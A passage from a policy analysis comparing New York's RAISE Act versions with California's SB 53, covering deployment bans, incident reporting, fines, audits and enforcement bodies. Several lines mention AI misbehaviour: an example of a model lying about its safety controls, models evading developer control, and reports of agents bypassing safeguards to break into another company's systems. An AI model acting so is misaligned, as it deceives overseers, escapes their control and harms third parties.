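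The developer would publish a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state's emergency services division could ask for a fuller copy, with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 53 has no equivalent safeguards requirement, since it lets a company decide how much risk is acceptable.

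The bill then barred a large developer from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploying" included a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company could have broken the ban while sincerely believing that its model was safe, because the text did not require the developer to have judged the model too risky. MultiState, however, describes the ban as covering models that the developer had determined to be too risky.

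Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, even if no one had been hurt. Stolen model weights, unauthorised use, a critical failure of controls and a model acting without a user's request counted as incidents if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could seek an injunction and sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

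### The governor's first offer

Governor Kathy Hochul did not ask the legislature to send her the bill until the second week of December. On 9 December she sent the legislature a "redline", a copy marked with the changes she wanted. It crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with the text of SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky reported this for the news site Transformer, citing two people who had reviewed the redline (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). Bloomberg Government reporters then saw the changes themselves and also found that they closely mirrored the Californian law (*NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech*, 2025).

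The offer dropped the deployment ban and replaced the test based on computing costs with one based on company revenue. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that it also gave companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents and cut the maximum penalty for any violation to $1 million. The detailed protocol became a "framework" describing a company's general approach.

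Tech:NYC, the state's technology trade group, had asked for something similar. Its president, Julie Samuels, argued that if New York adopted California's framework, the two states would have "created a national standard". But Lapowsky's sources said the redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked, because the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's.

Hochul had taken campaign money from both supporters and opponents of the bill, so the donations do little to explain why she chose California's text. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her, according to Lapowsky. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, had each held one too. A spokesperson for the governor said donations had no effect on her decisions.

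Supporters outside the legislature tried to pressure the governor directly. A December online post, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, suggested that readers phone her. It cited a prediction market that put the bill's chance of becoming law at 80%, but warned that even a badly weakened version would count. Encode also worked on the RAISE Act, but the press accounts of the December talks do not name it or any other safety group as a participant, so it is unknown how much the groups influenced the final terms.

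Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, wanted a stronger law than California's. Legislative leaders would not accept a mere copy of California's law either, and a veto looked likely unless the governor changed her position, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

Their threat to let the bill die was credible because they would have gained little from a copy of SB 53. That law already bound the large developers in California, so repeating its rules would mainly have let New York's Attorney General punish violations too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between the rewrite and a veto. Hochul may have had more to lose if the bill failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI, and a veto a week later would have undermined her claim that New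 York was leading "in the absence of federal leadership".

### The December agreement

Hochul, Bores and Gounardes negotiated during the final week, and she signed the bill on 19 December, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The agreed chapter amendment was still based on SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that legislators had restored the 72-hour deadline, tightened the wording on safety plans and secured a new oversight office. The maximum penalty for repeat violations rose from $1 million in Hochul's offer to $3 million. The amendment did not restore the deployment ban or the test of computing costs.

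Hochul wrote in her approval memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That fairly describes parts of the June text. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also found the original protocol less prescriptive about governance and mitigation than the framework that replaced it, which must cover ten listed subjects. But vagueness does not explain why the largest fine had to fall from $30 million to $3 million, or why a company's revenue should matter more than what it spends on training.

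In January 2026, legislators introduced an amending bill to put the agreement into law, and the Assembly gave it final passage on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of that year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new law repealed the whole article she had signed in December and replaced it with a new one.

The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, or about 19 March. Read literally, it therefore banned the deployment of unreasonably dangerous models in New York for about a week, though everyone involved knew that the replacement was coming. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027.

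Some December summaries are unreliable on the act's terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed the new oversight office alongside the old computing-cost test and harm threshold. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, credited the governor with letting developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, but the June bill already allowed this.

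### The four texts compared

The final terms below come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Press reports did not cover every point of the governor's first offer, so an asterisk marks each entry based on the assumption that she kept SB 53's term.

| Subject | Passed, June 2025 | First offer, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
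| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Other frontier developers | No duties | Lighter duties* | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count | 100 or more | More than 50* | More than 50 | More than 50 |
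| Safety document | Protocol with protections that appropriately reduce risk | Framework describing the company's approach | Framework describing in detail how the company handles risk | Framework describing the company's approach |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable on evidence of increased risk | Reportable after death or injury* | Reportable after death or injury | Reportable after death or injury |
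| Who receives the reports | Attorney General and emergency services division | Not reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Cal OES |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Rulemaking | None | Not reported | General power for the new office | Cal OES may accept federal reporting standards |
| Registration and fees | None | Not reported | Required of large frontier developers | None |

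### What the deployment ban would have done

The ban was the only provision in any of these texts that directly forbade a company to release a dangerous model. For example, if a large developer had found that its new model gave expert-level help in making a pathogen, and that users could easily get round the safeguards, the June bill would have barred it from releasing the model in that condition. If the developer had released it anyway, the Attorney General could have sought a fine and asked a judge to order the model's withdrawal.

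Under the final law, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, which it can do on the day of the release. Whether the release is legal depends on what the company's framework promises. If it promises to hold back such a model, the release breaks the law and the company could owe $1 million. If it promises only that executives will weigh the risks, the company has probably complied.

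The June bill's requirement to put appropriate safeguards in place could also have delayed a release. The ban went further because it would have applied even to a model that no available safeguard could make safe enough.

It had two weaknesses. The bill did not define "unreasonable", whereas SB 1047 had at least listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Hochul's complaint about specificity is strongest here, but she could have asked for a definition. The bill also did not require developers to send the state their test results before a release, so the Attorney General would often have learned of the danger too late to prevent it. If a developer had published the model's weights, no court could have recalled every copy.

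The final law's penalty section also leaves out injunctions. It provides only for fines, although the act preserves remedies under other laws.

New York's final law has one bar on deployment. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its fees. The bar applies however safe the model is, and a developer that has filed and paid may be able to release a dangerous model legally. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed.

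### Who and what the law covers now

The change from computing costs to revenue mainly benefits well-funded companies that don't yet have much revenue. The June bill would have imposed every duty on them. As under SB 53, they now have only the lighter duties, and the Attorney General can seek fines only from large frontier developers. MultiState thinks both versions cover the most advanced companies, which is probably right for now.

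The final law also dropped a rule on knowledge distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The June bill treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. Lapowsky reported that the rule was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, and one of her sources said that removing it "let China off the hook".

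That overstates the rule's effect. The duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models. Under the June bill, a company that had distilled one model for $6 million and trained nothing else would have had a frontier model but no obligations.

The rewrite broadened the law in some respects. It lowered the harm threshold from 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50. It also added a third kind of danger to the definition, a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and removed a limit on harm caused by other people. Under the June bill, harm from someone else's misuse of a model counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

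The lower threshold widens the range of dangers a company has to assess and describe. But the final law requires the harm to come from a single incident and sets no limit on how much catastrophic risk a developer may take.

### Where New York goes further than California

The 72-hour reporting deadline is the sponsors' best-known win. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did, whichever comes first. A company therefore cannot delay its report by keeping an investigation open. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies.

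The legislators kept the deadline, but it no longer covers most of the incidents it was meant for, because the final law copies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. For example, developers no longer have to report a theft of model weights that hurts nobody.

The wording on safety frameworks is a smaller gain. New York's law requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The New York wording gives the Attorney General some basis for arguing that a vague framework breaks the law, though a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

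The rulemaking power may matter more in the long run. The new office can adopt regulations to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The act's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and sending frameworks to the office. The office might be able to use this power to ask for more warnings before harm occurs, without waiting for another bill. It probably could not restore the deployment ban, because the additional requirements it may consider all concern information.

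Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. In California, a developer can change the schedule by telling the state in writing. New York's office can share the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The public cannot obtain them under New York's freedom of information law.

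Large frontier developers must also register, which SB 53 does not require. Their disclosure statements must name contacts for the state and, for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more. They must renew the statement at least every two years and share the cost of running the office.

New York's law, unlike California's, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this may help it survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits states' power to burden interstate trade.

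### Preparing to enforce the law

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services. In September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman, the office's first full-time employee, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Gilman had been general counsel at Theta Lake, a compliance technology company. Hochul also said she was looking for ways to build on the law.

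Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on the announcement, puts the state's budget for implementing the act at $10.4 million, for computer systems and staff. California's Department of Justice had expected to spend about $2 million a year on SB 53. The figures are not directly comparable, because New York's includes setup costs, but they suggest that New York is taking administration seriously. The state had not said how many people DIGIT would employ.

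DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The department's guidance gives companies 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter to file their summaries of internal risk (National Law Review, 2026). On that schedule, the summaries for the law's first quarter would be due by the end of April 2027. DIGIT's first annual report is due in January 2028, a year after California's.

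The Paypers (2026) reported that Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, a state university, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. It could supply some of the outside scrutiny that the RAISE Act lost when the audits were dropped. But the act gives the centre no right to test companies' models or inspect their records, so it may have to rely on published documents and voluntary access.

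On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the act. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes it as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. Late that month the office was still hiring attorneys for it. The unit will also handle laws on chatbots, data security and intimate images.

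The two bodies depend on each other. DIGIT receives the incident reports and can impose penalties over registration and fees, but only the Attorney General can sue a company for hiding an incident or breaking its own framework. Under the June bill, incident reports would have gone straight to the Attorney General. Now James's unit will see them only if DIGIT passes them on. The unit may also hear from AI industry workers, whom James's office urged in a September alert to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity.

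## The case that the narrower laws were wins

Governor Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with California's text. Ten days later, on 19 December 2025, Senator Gounardes called the signed law "an enormous win for the safety of our communities". In the same release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), he and Assemblymember Bores celebrated passing the bill despite lobbyists and venture capitalists who had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. They did not mention the ban on deploying dangerous models, which the governor had removed.

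The sponsors of SB 53 had celebrated that September. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) was mostly about CalCompute. In a second release, from the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle said that Californians now had "the ability to hold AI developers accountable to the public interest". She also claimed "an investment in the computing power" for future innovation, although SB 53 sets aside no money for computing power. The Future of Life Institute had signed the sponsors' August letter, and its head of US policy, in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025), called the signing a "landmark moment" because lawmakers had finally begun to put basic protections around advanced AI.

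### Three meanings of "win"

Supporters who call the laws a win may mean any of three things:

- a law passed
- companies changed their conduct
- stronger law became easier to pass

It is easy to confirm that a law passed, but harder to tell whether it changed what companies do. That requires comparing their conduct now with what they would have done anyway, which is difficult when several of them already published safety policies. Whether stronger laws became easier to pass can only be judged from later bills.

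The three may not occur together. A law might change nothing inside the companies but still give legislators reports and an office to build on, or it might improve companies' conduct but persuade legislators that they had dealt with the problem.

Olle's remark about accountability was justified as soon as the bill was signed, because it concerns a new legal power. Gounardes's claim about the safety of communities is a prediction about conduct that nobody could have tested that day. The Future of Life Institute presented SB 53 partly as a sign of its movement's growing momentum, which is a claim about future laws.

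At a conference in Washington in February 2026, Senator Wiener said it was too soon to judge SB 53's success, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026). The law had been in force for about six weeks.

### Voluntary promises became legal duties

Encode made this argument most directly. When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told the group's readers he was thrilled that the bill "codifies the voluntary commitments made by major tech companies". *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, published by Wiener's office that September, used nearly the same words. Outside analysts saw the law the same way. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls the conversion of corporate commitments into public accountability "the central story".

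Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked little more than bad publicity. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow whatever framework it publishes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The sponsors used the companies' earlier promises to argue both that the bill would cost little and that it would achieve something. These arguments are in tension, because a duty to keep promises changes nothing if the companies would have kept them all anyway. The law matters for a company that would otherwise have dropped its promises or that had never made any. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, cites xAI as a developer that had been criticized for opaque safety testing and that SB 53 compels to be more open. For the more careful companies, the law serves more to keep them from abandoning their promises later.

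This case also depends on companies not weakening their promises once those promises become enforceable. If the threat of fines led most companies to write looser frameworks than their old policies, the law would be enforcing weaker promises than the ones they had already made voluntarily.

Wiener has a partial answer that doesn't depend on fines. When critics said SB 53 let companies grade their own homework, he replied that "the public and experts and everyone else gets to grade it", and that the world would know which companies had "cruddy" protocols. Public scrutiny could work even on a vague framework, since readers can see that it is vague. But it works only if readers have enough information to judge and companies care what they conclude.

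### A common floor weakens the incentive to cut safety work

Bores gave the fullest version of this argument. In March 2025, when the RAISE Act still included outside audits, he said in City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* (2025) that most large developers were already close to complying. He said the bill would prevent "an economic incentive for any of them to say, 'We want to rush ahead'". Encode made the same point in July, saying SB 53 would "level the playing field".

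Later that year, after Newsom had signed SB 53 but before Hochul had acted, Bores explained the race in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. In his example, Company A spends six months on safety testing. Company B spends three, launches first and takes some of A's customers. A then cuts its testing to three months for its next model, then to two, then to one. Neither company wants to cause harm, but the one that tests longer loses customers.

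Bores took his remedy from New York's cybersecurity rules, which require companies that hold consumer data to maintain reasonable security and report breaches, and let the Attorney General sue those that don't. He noted that the state had imposed such rules on financial institutions in 2017 and on other businesses in 2019, and that financial firms had not moved to Delaware.

The argument fits the June bill he was defending better than the law that passed. The June bill set a minimum standard by barring developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the final law, Company B can publish a framework that promises three months of testing, follow it and still launch first. The final act has a counterpart to the duty to report breaches but not to the duty to maintain reasonable security, because each developer decides for itself how much catastrophic risk to accept.

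A weaker version of this argument still holds. Company B can no longer cut its testing below what its framework promises without breaking the law or publishing a new framework and explaining the change. If A had been cutting its own tests only because it suspected B of doing so in secret, A can now check. Anthropic made a similar argument when it endorsed SB 53. But this slows the race only if customers, employees or investors think less of B for its shorter tests. If they don't care, publication might make things worse by showing A how much it could cut without standing out. It also works only if the rivals A worries about have the same duties, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to publish a framework.

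### Reports give governments evidence they lacked

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project said in July 2025 that SB 53 would provide "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure". After the bill passed, Jessica Newman, who studies AI risk management at Berkeley, said it would produce public information that "helps surface signs of threats in a timely manner".

Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 requires developers to report models that deceive them, which it believed no other government required. In its example, a developer finds during routine testing that a model is lying about the effectiveness of controls meant to stop it from helping with a biological weapon. The office also compared SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. California's disclosures are less detailed but public.

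This premise appeals to people who disagree about regulation. Brookings describes the law as a way to build the evidence for future rules without freezing the technology. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises the law for giving the state data about risks as they emerge. Reports could show that stronger rules are necessary or unnecessary, so someone who doubts the danger can support collecting the reports.

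The reports are useful as a warning only if they arrive before the harm. The rule on deception can produce early reports, but most of the other incident categories require a death or an injury first. The confidential summaries on internal use may fill part of the gap if companies write them candidly and the state has staff who can tell a worrying summary from a routine one. Legislators also need to learn what the reports contain, but the summaries are secret. New York is better placed to inform them. Bores said in May 2026 that the RAISE Act had set up an office to gather data and suggest further changes, according to the New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026).

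### Legislators can amend a law in force

Wiener came closest to saying that a vetoed bill protects no one. At the February conference, he conceded that SB 53 did not include everything people might want. "We tried one approach, the governor vetoed it, and now we try another approach," he said.

If Newsom would have refused anything stronger than the text he signed, SB 53 gave California two years of disclosure duties that it would not otherwise have had. The law took effect in January 2026, and Newsom's term runs until January 2027. If the sponsors had held out for a bill like SB 1047, the next governor could have signed it in autumn 2027 at the earliest, and it would normally have taken effect in January 2028.

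Both laws also include some provisions for change. When Newsom signed SB 53, Governor Newsom's office (2025) listed the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations among the law's main features, under "Responsiveness". New York's office can go further and write rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported Wiener's prediction that third-party audits could return under California's next governor. Some of this change has come sooner than he predicted. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that Newsom himself had signed a framework for independent assessments.

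Being able to amend a law helps the advocates only if the amendments strengthen it. An industry that opposes audits can tell legislators to wait and see how the existing law works, and legislators who have just passed one AI safety bill may prefer to move on. Wiener said in February that he did not plan to introduce an AI bill that year, though he expected colleagues to do so. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. That finding supports the sponsors' judgement about what could pass in 2025, but it is also a reason to doubt that strengthening the laws would be easy.

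### Two large states with matching rules set a national standard

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025) wrote in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* that the two states could together create "a new, de facto national standard". That December, Axios similarly described the result as "de facto safety rules" for the whole country while Congress struggled to agree on rules of its own.

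Where disclosure is concerned, I think little more is needed than the two signatures.

People in any state can read a framework that a company posts on its website, and a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release has tested it for users everywhere. But only the attorneys general of California and New York can sue under these laws.

Gounardes and Bores were writing about the June version of the RAISE Act, which went well beyond California's law. Tech:NYC had used the same idea to argue that New York should copy California, and it welcomed the final alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025). If the two laws are valuable because they match, every stronger provision in a third state reduces that value. Advocates who rely on this premise therefore have to explain why the standard should be a minimum that states can exceed.

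In February, Wiener said SB 53 would make a "good national standard" but need not be the only one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) was more critical, citing the Working Group's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient". A practical standard set by two states leaves the others free to do more, while a federal law with the same content might stop them. CSIS expected the state laws to serve as a possible model for such a federal law.

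### Supporters who called the laws a beginning

Few prominent supporters claimed that the laws were enough. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, endorsing SB 53 in July 2025, called greater transparency "an important step" towards addressing the risks, and his colleague Yoshua Bengio also spoke of a step. Kleinman wrote of a "landmark moment" and said in the same sentence that "more work remains".

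Bores was the bluntest, replying "It doesn't go far enough" when asked in May 2026 whether the RAISE Act was good enough. He called it the strongest AI safety law in the country and added, "I'm embarrassed by that fact on behalf of the country." He also acknowledged that it was weaker than the bill the legislature had passed, and weaker still than his earlier drafts. In February 2026, while running for Congress, he published a plan for federal law that proposed independent safety testing of powerful models, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026).

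Wiener was also running for Congress, and Scott Wiener's campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) contains both the large claim and the modest one. It credits him with passing "sweeping AI guardrails", which is generous for a law that an Assembly committee had called much narrower than its predecessor. A page later it states that "transparency is not enough". His federal proposals show how much he thought SB 53 had left undone:

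| Subject | SB 53 | Wiener's federal platform |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company sets its own | Minimum standards for all developers |
| Outside checks | Companies disclose any they use | Independent third parties verify compliance |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | "Steep fines" |
| Repeated, wilful violations | No special penalty | Courts could halt development until the company complied |
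| Model specifications | No duty to publish them in full | Published in full, except for sensitive trade secrets |

In September 2026 Wiener, Bores, Gounardes and two Illinois legislators asked the leading AI companies to agree among themselves to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, cited reports that OpenAI's agents had bypassed their safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies would enter the agreement voluntarily, and third parties would verify it. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that the agreement was no replacement for government action, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments were then moving.

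## The case that too much was conceded

In November 2025, about two months after Newsom signed SB 53, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the law "a good first step for transparency" but said it would be "woefully inadequate" for the whole country. The group wrote in its memo that SB 53 has no system for checking whether companies keep their commitments, sets no standard for what they must commit to, is hard to update, and gives officials no emergency powers. It also quoted Newsom's own remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

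The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* had already called SB 53 a weaker sequel to SB 1047 that September, but as a reason to expect Newsom to sign it rather than as a complaint.

Bores, Gounardes and fellow legislators later wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that coordinated efforts to pace AI development were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains such a mechanism, but SB 1047 did not contain one either. The statement therefore suggests that the laws are insufficient, not that their sponsors bargained badly.

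### A framework that promises little

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that nothing in SB 53 would stop a large company from writing, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had read the bill in much the same way, writing that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company could comply by stating that it does not deal with the risk.

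The statute is a little stricter than that. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a framework as a set of documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Attorney General can seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document". A statement that the company does nothing is hard to describe as a protocol for mitigating risk. Courts must also interpret the act liberally in line with its purposes, which would help the Attorney General argue that such a statement does not comply.

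Still, a company could probably comply with very little. Suppose its framework says that staff test each model for help with biological weapons, using whatever methods they consider suitable, and that executives weigh the results and decide on safeguards case by case. In California, that and a few similar sentences on each of the other required subjects would probably be enough. The memo exaggerates how empty a framework can be, but it is correct that the law sets no standard of safety. Such a framework would be riskier in New York, because the law there demands detail.

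The memo also claimed that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use does not have to mitigate it "in any way". This is true if the company has made no definite commitments in its framework. If it has committed there to restricting any model that crosses a certain danger threshold, SB 53 requires it to do so.

Supporters reply that it was too early to set standards. In San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project said people "don't really know what the harms are going to be". He called transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy" that could help legislators target later rules. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) also described SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

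This is a good reason not to write a detailed list of tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to drop a general duty of care. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care did not require legislators to predict the harms, because developers and courts would have applied it to whatever risks appeared. Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed as an example of a law with real standards, but Hochul's rewrite soon removed them.

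*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary, called the law "a pretty great step", but one reader worried that its ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk might lead companies to avoid the subject. Other readers answered that companies still have to publish their frameworks and risk assessments, and that the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The publication requirements do not cover interviews or blog posts, though, where saying nothing is safest. The effect is probably small, because companies already had commercial reasons not to talk about disasters.

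### Weakening a framework later

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a company that wanted to discard a commitment could "swiftly do so simply by publishing an updated policy", even at the expense of public safety. Neither state's law forbids this. But the group did not mention that the company would have to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days.

The laws do not say what counts as a good justification for weakening a framework. A company that did so for commercial reasons could admit it, for example by writing that its competitors had dropped a test and it wanted to keep up, or it could give a vague explanation. If it invented a safety reason, it might break the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk and be fined.

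The 30-day period could cause more trouble than the lack of a standard. Suppose a company removes a safeguard from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without it on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The company could argue that it followed its current framework and met the deadline. The Attorney General could answer that a company must comply with the framework it has published, which until 30 March was the old one. The text does not settle the question. If the company is right, the public would not learn of the removal until four weeks after the model came out.

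Legislators could have required companies to publish changes to their frameworks before the changes took effect, while still allowing them to make changes. There is a reasonable case for allowing changes, since tests improve, safeguards become outdated, and a company that could never withdraw a promise would make fewer of them.

### What outsiders can check

Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that without audits, California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and might enforce the law "only in fairly egregious cases". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* similarly described enforcement as more "trust" than "verify". In *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*, Munoz (2025) reported that Hamid Ekbia, who directs an institute for autonomous systems policy at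 Syracuse University, thought the law put the burden on whistleblowers instead of holding companies accountable. But Ekbia also thought it was perhaps the best anyone could hope for at the time.

The critics overlooked one source of evidence, the companies' own publications. If a framework promises that outsiders will test every new model, and a transparency report shows that no outsider tested one, any reader can spot the violation, even if it is not egregious. But readers cannot see whether the company tested a model competently, protected its weights as promised or followed its rules on internal use. The objection holds for violations like these, and a serious violation could easily be one of them.

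Redactions add to the problem because SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not let the government review what a company has blacked out of its safety plan, as San Francisco Public Press pointed out. But companies must keep the unredacted text for five years, which would make little sense unless someone might later demand it, for example in a lawsuit. The Attorney General would first need grounds to sue. In New York, the new office can consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks, but the New York State Senate's text does not specify whether the office could insist on unredacted copies.

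California requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, objected to this rule, telling San Francisco Public Press that the theft of model weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. She praised the RAISE Act for closing this gap, but Hochul's rewrite reopened it.

Supporters can reply that the audits removed from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, so California has time to restore them. MultiState expected advocates to push for audits in both California and New York, and Illinois has since required them. The reply is fair about timing, but it does not help anyone judge the frameworks that companies are following in the meantime.

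It is harder to say whether the sponsors got anything in return for the audits. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the late amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the outlet asked who was involved in individual edits, a Wiener spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

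New York's bill had lost its audit requirement before the legislature voted, so critics should not blame the governor for the loss. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) wrongly lists audits among the provisions that her amendments removed.

### The size of the fine

San Francisco Public Press expected SB 53 to cover five Bay Area companies, which it valued at nearly $5.7 trillion in total. It calculated that a maximum fine of $1 million for an event that injured or killed 50 people would come to $20,000 per person.

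SB 53 fines a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. A developer that did none of these things would owe no fine under SB 53, even if its model caused a disaster that killed many people.

The critics are right that the fine is small. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If such a company could release a profitable model a week earlier by breaking its framework, the fine alone would do little to deter it.

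The $1 million maximum applies to each violation, but SB 53 does not say how to count them. The text gives little support for counting each day that a company ignores its framework as a separate violation, a reading under which the total could grow quickly. Legislators can write a daily penalty when they want one. In New York's act, the $1,000 fine for failing to register expressly applies to each day, but the fine for breaking a framework does not.

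Tsalidis defended even a low fine, describing technology companies as "very transactional" and saying that without a financial penalty "there's absolutely no reason to comply". Her argument supports having a fine, but not one this small, since a transactional company would compare the fine with what it could earn by breaking the law. A better defence is that a lawsuit by the Attorney General could harm a company far more than the fine would, through bad publicity and what the case might reveal about its safety work.

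People who wanted the law to make developers pay for the harm their models cause lost more. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates that liability, though both preserve rights and remedies under other laws and so don't give companies immunity. Transformer suggested that published safety policies could help in later lawsuits by showing judges and juries what counts as an industry standard or reasonable care.

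That could also help the companies. If most of them publish weak frameworks, a defendant can argue that it did what was normal in the industry. An injured person would still have to prove her case under general law, which could be difficult if a third party had misused the model.

### A floor or a ceiling

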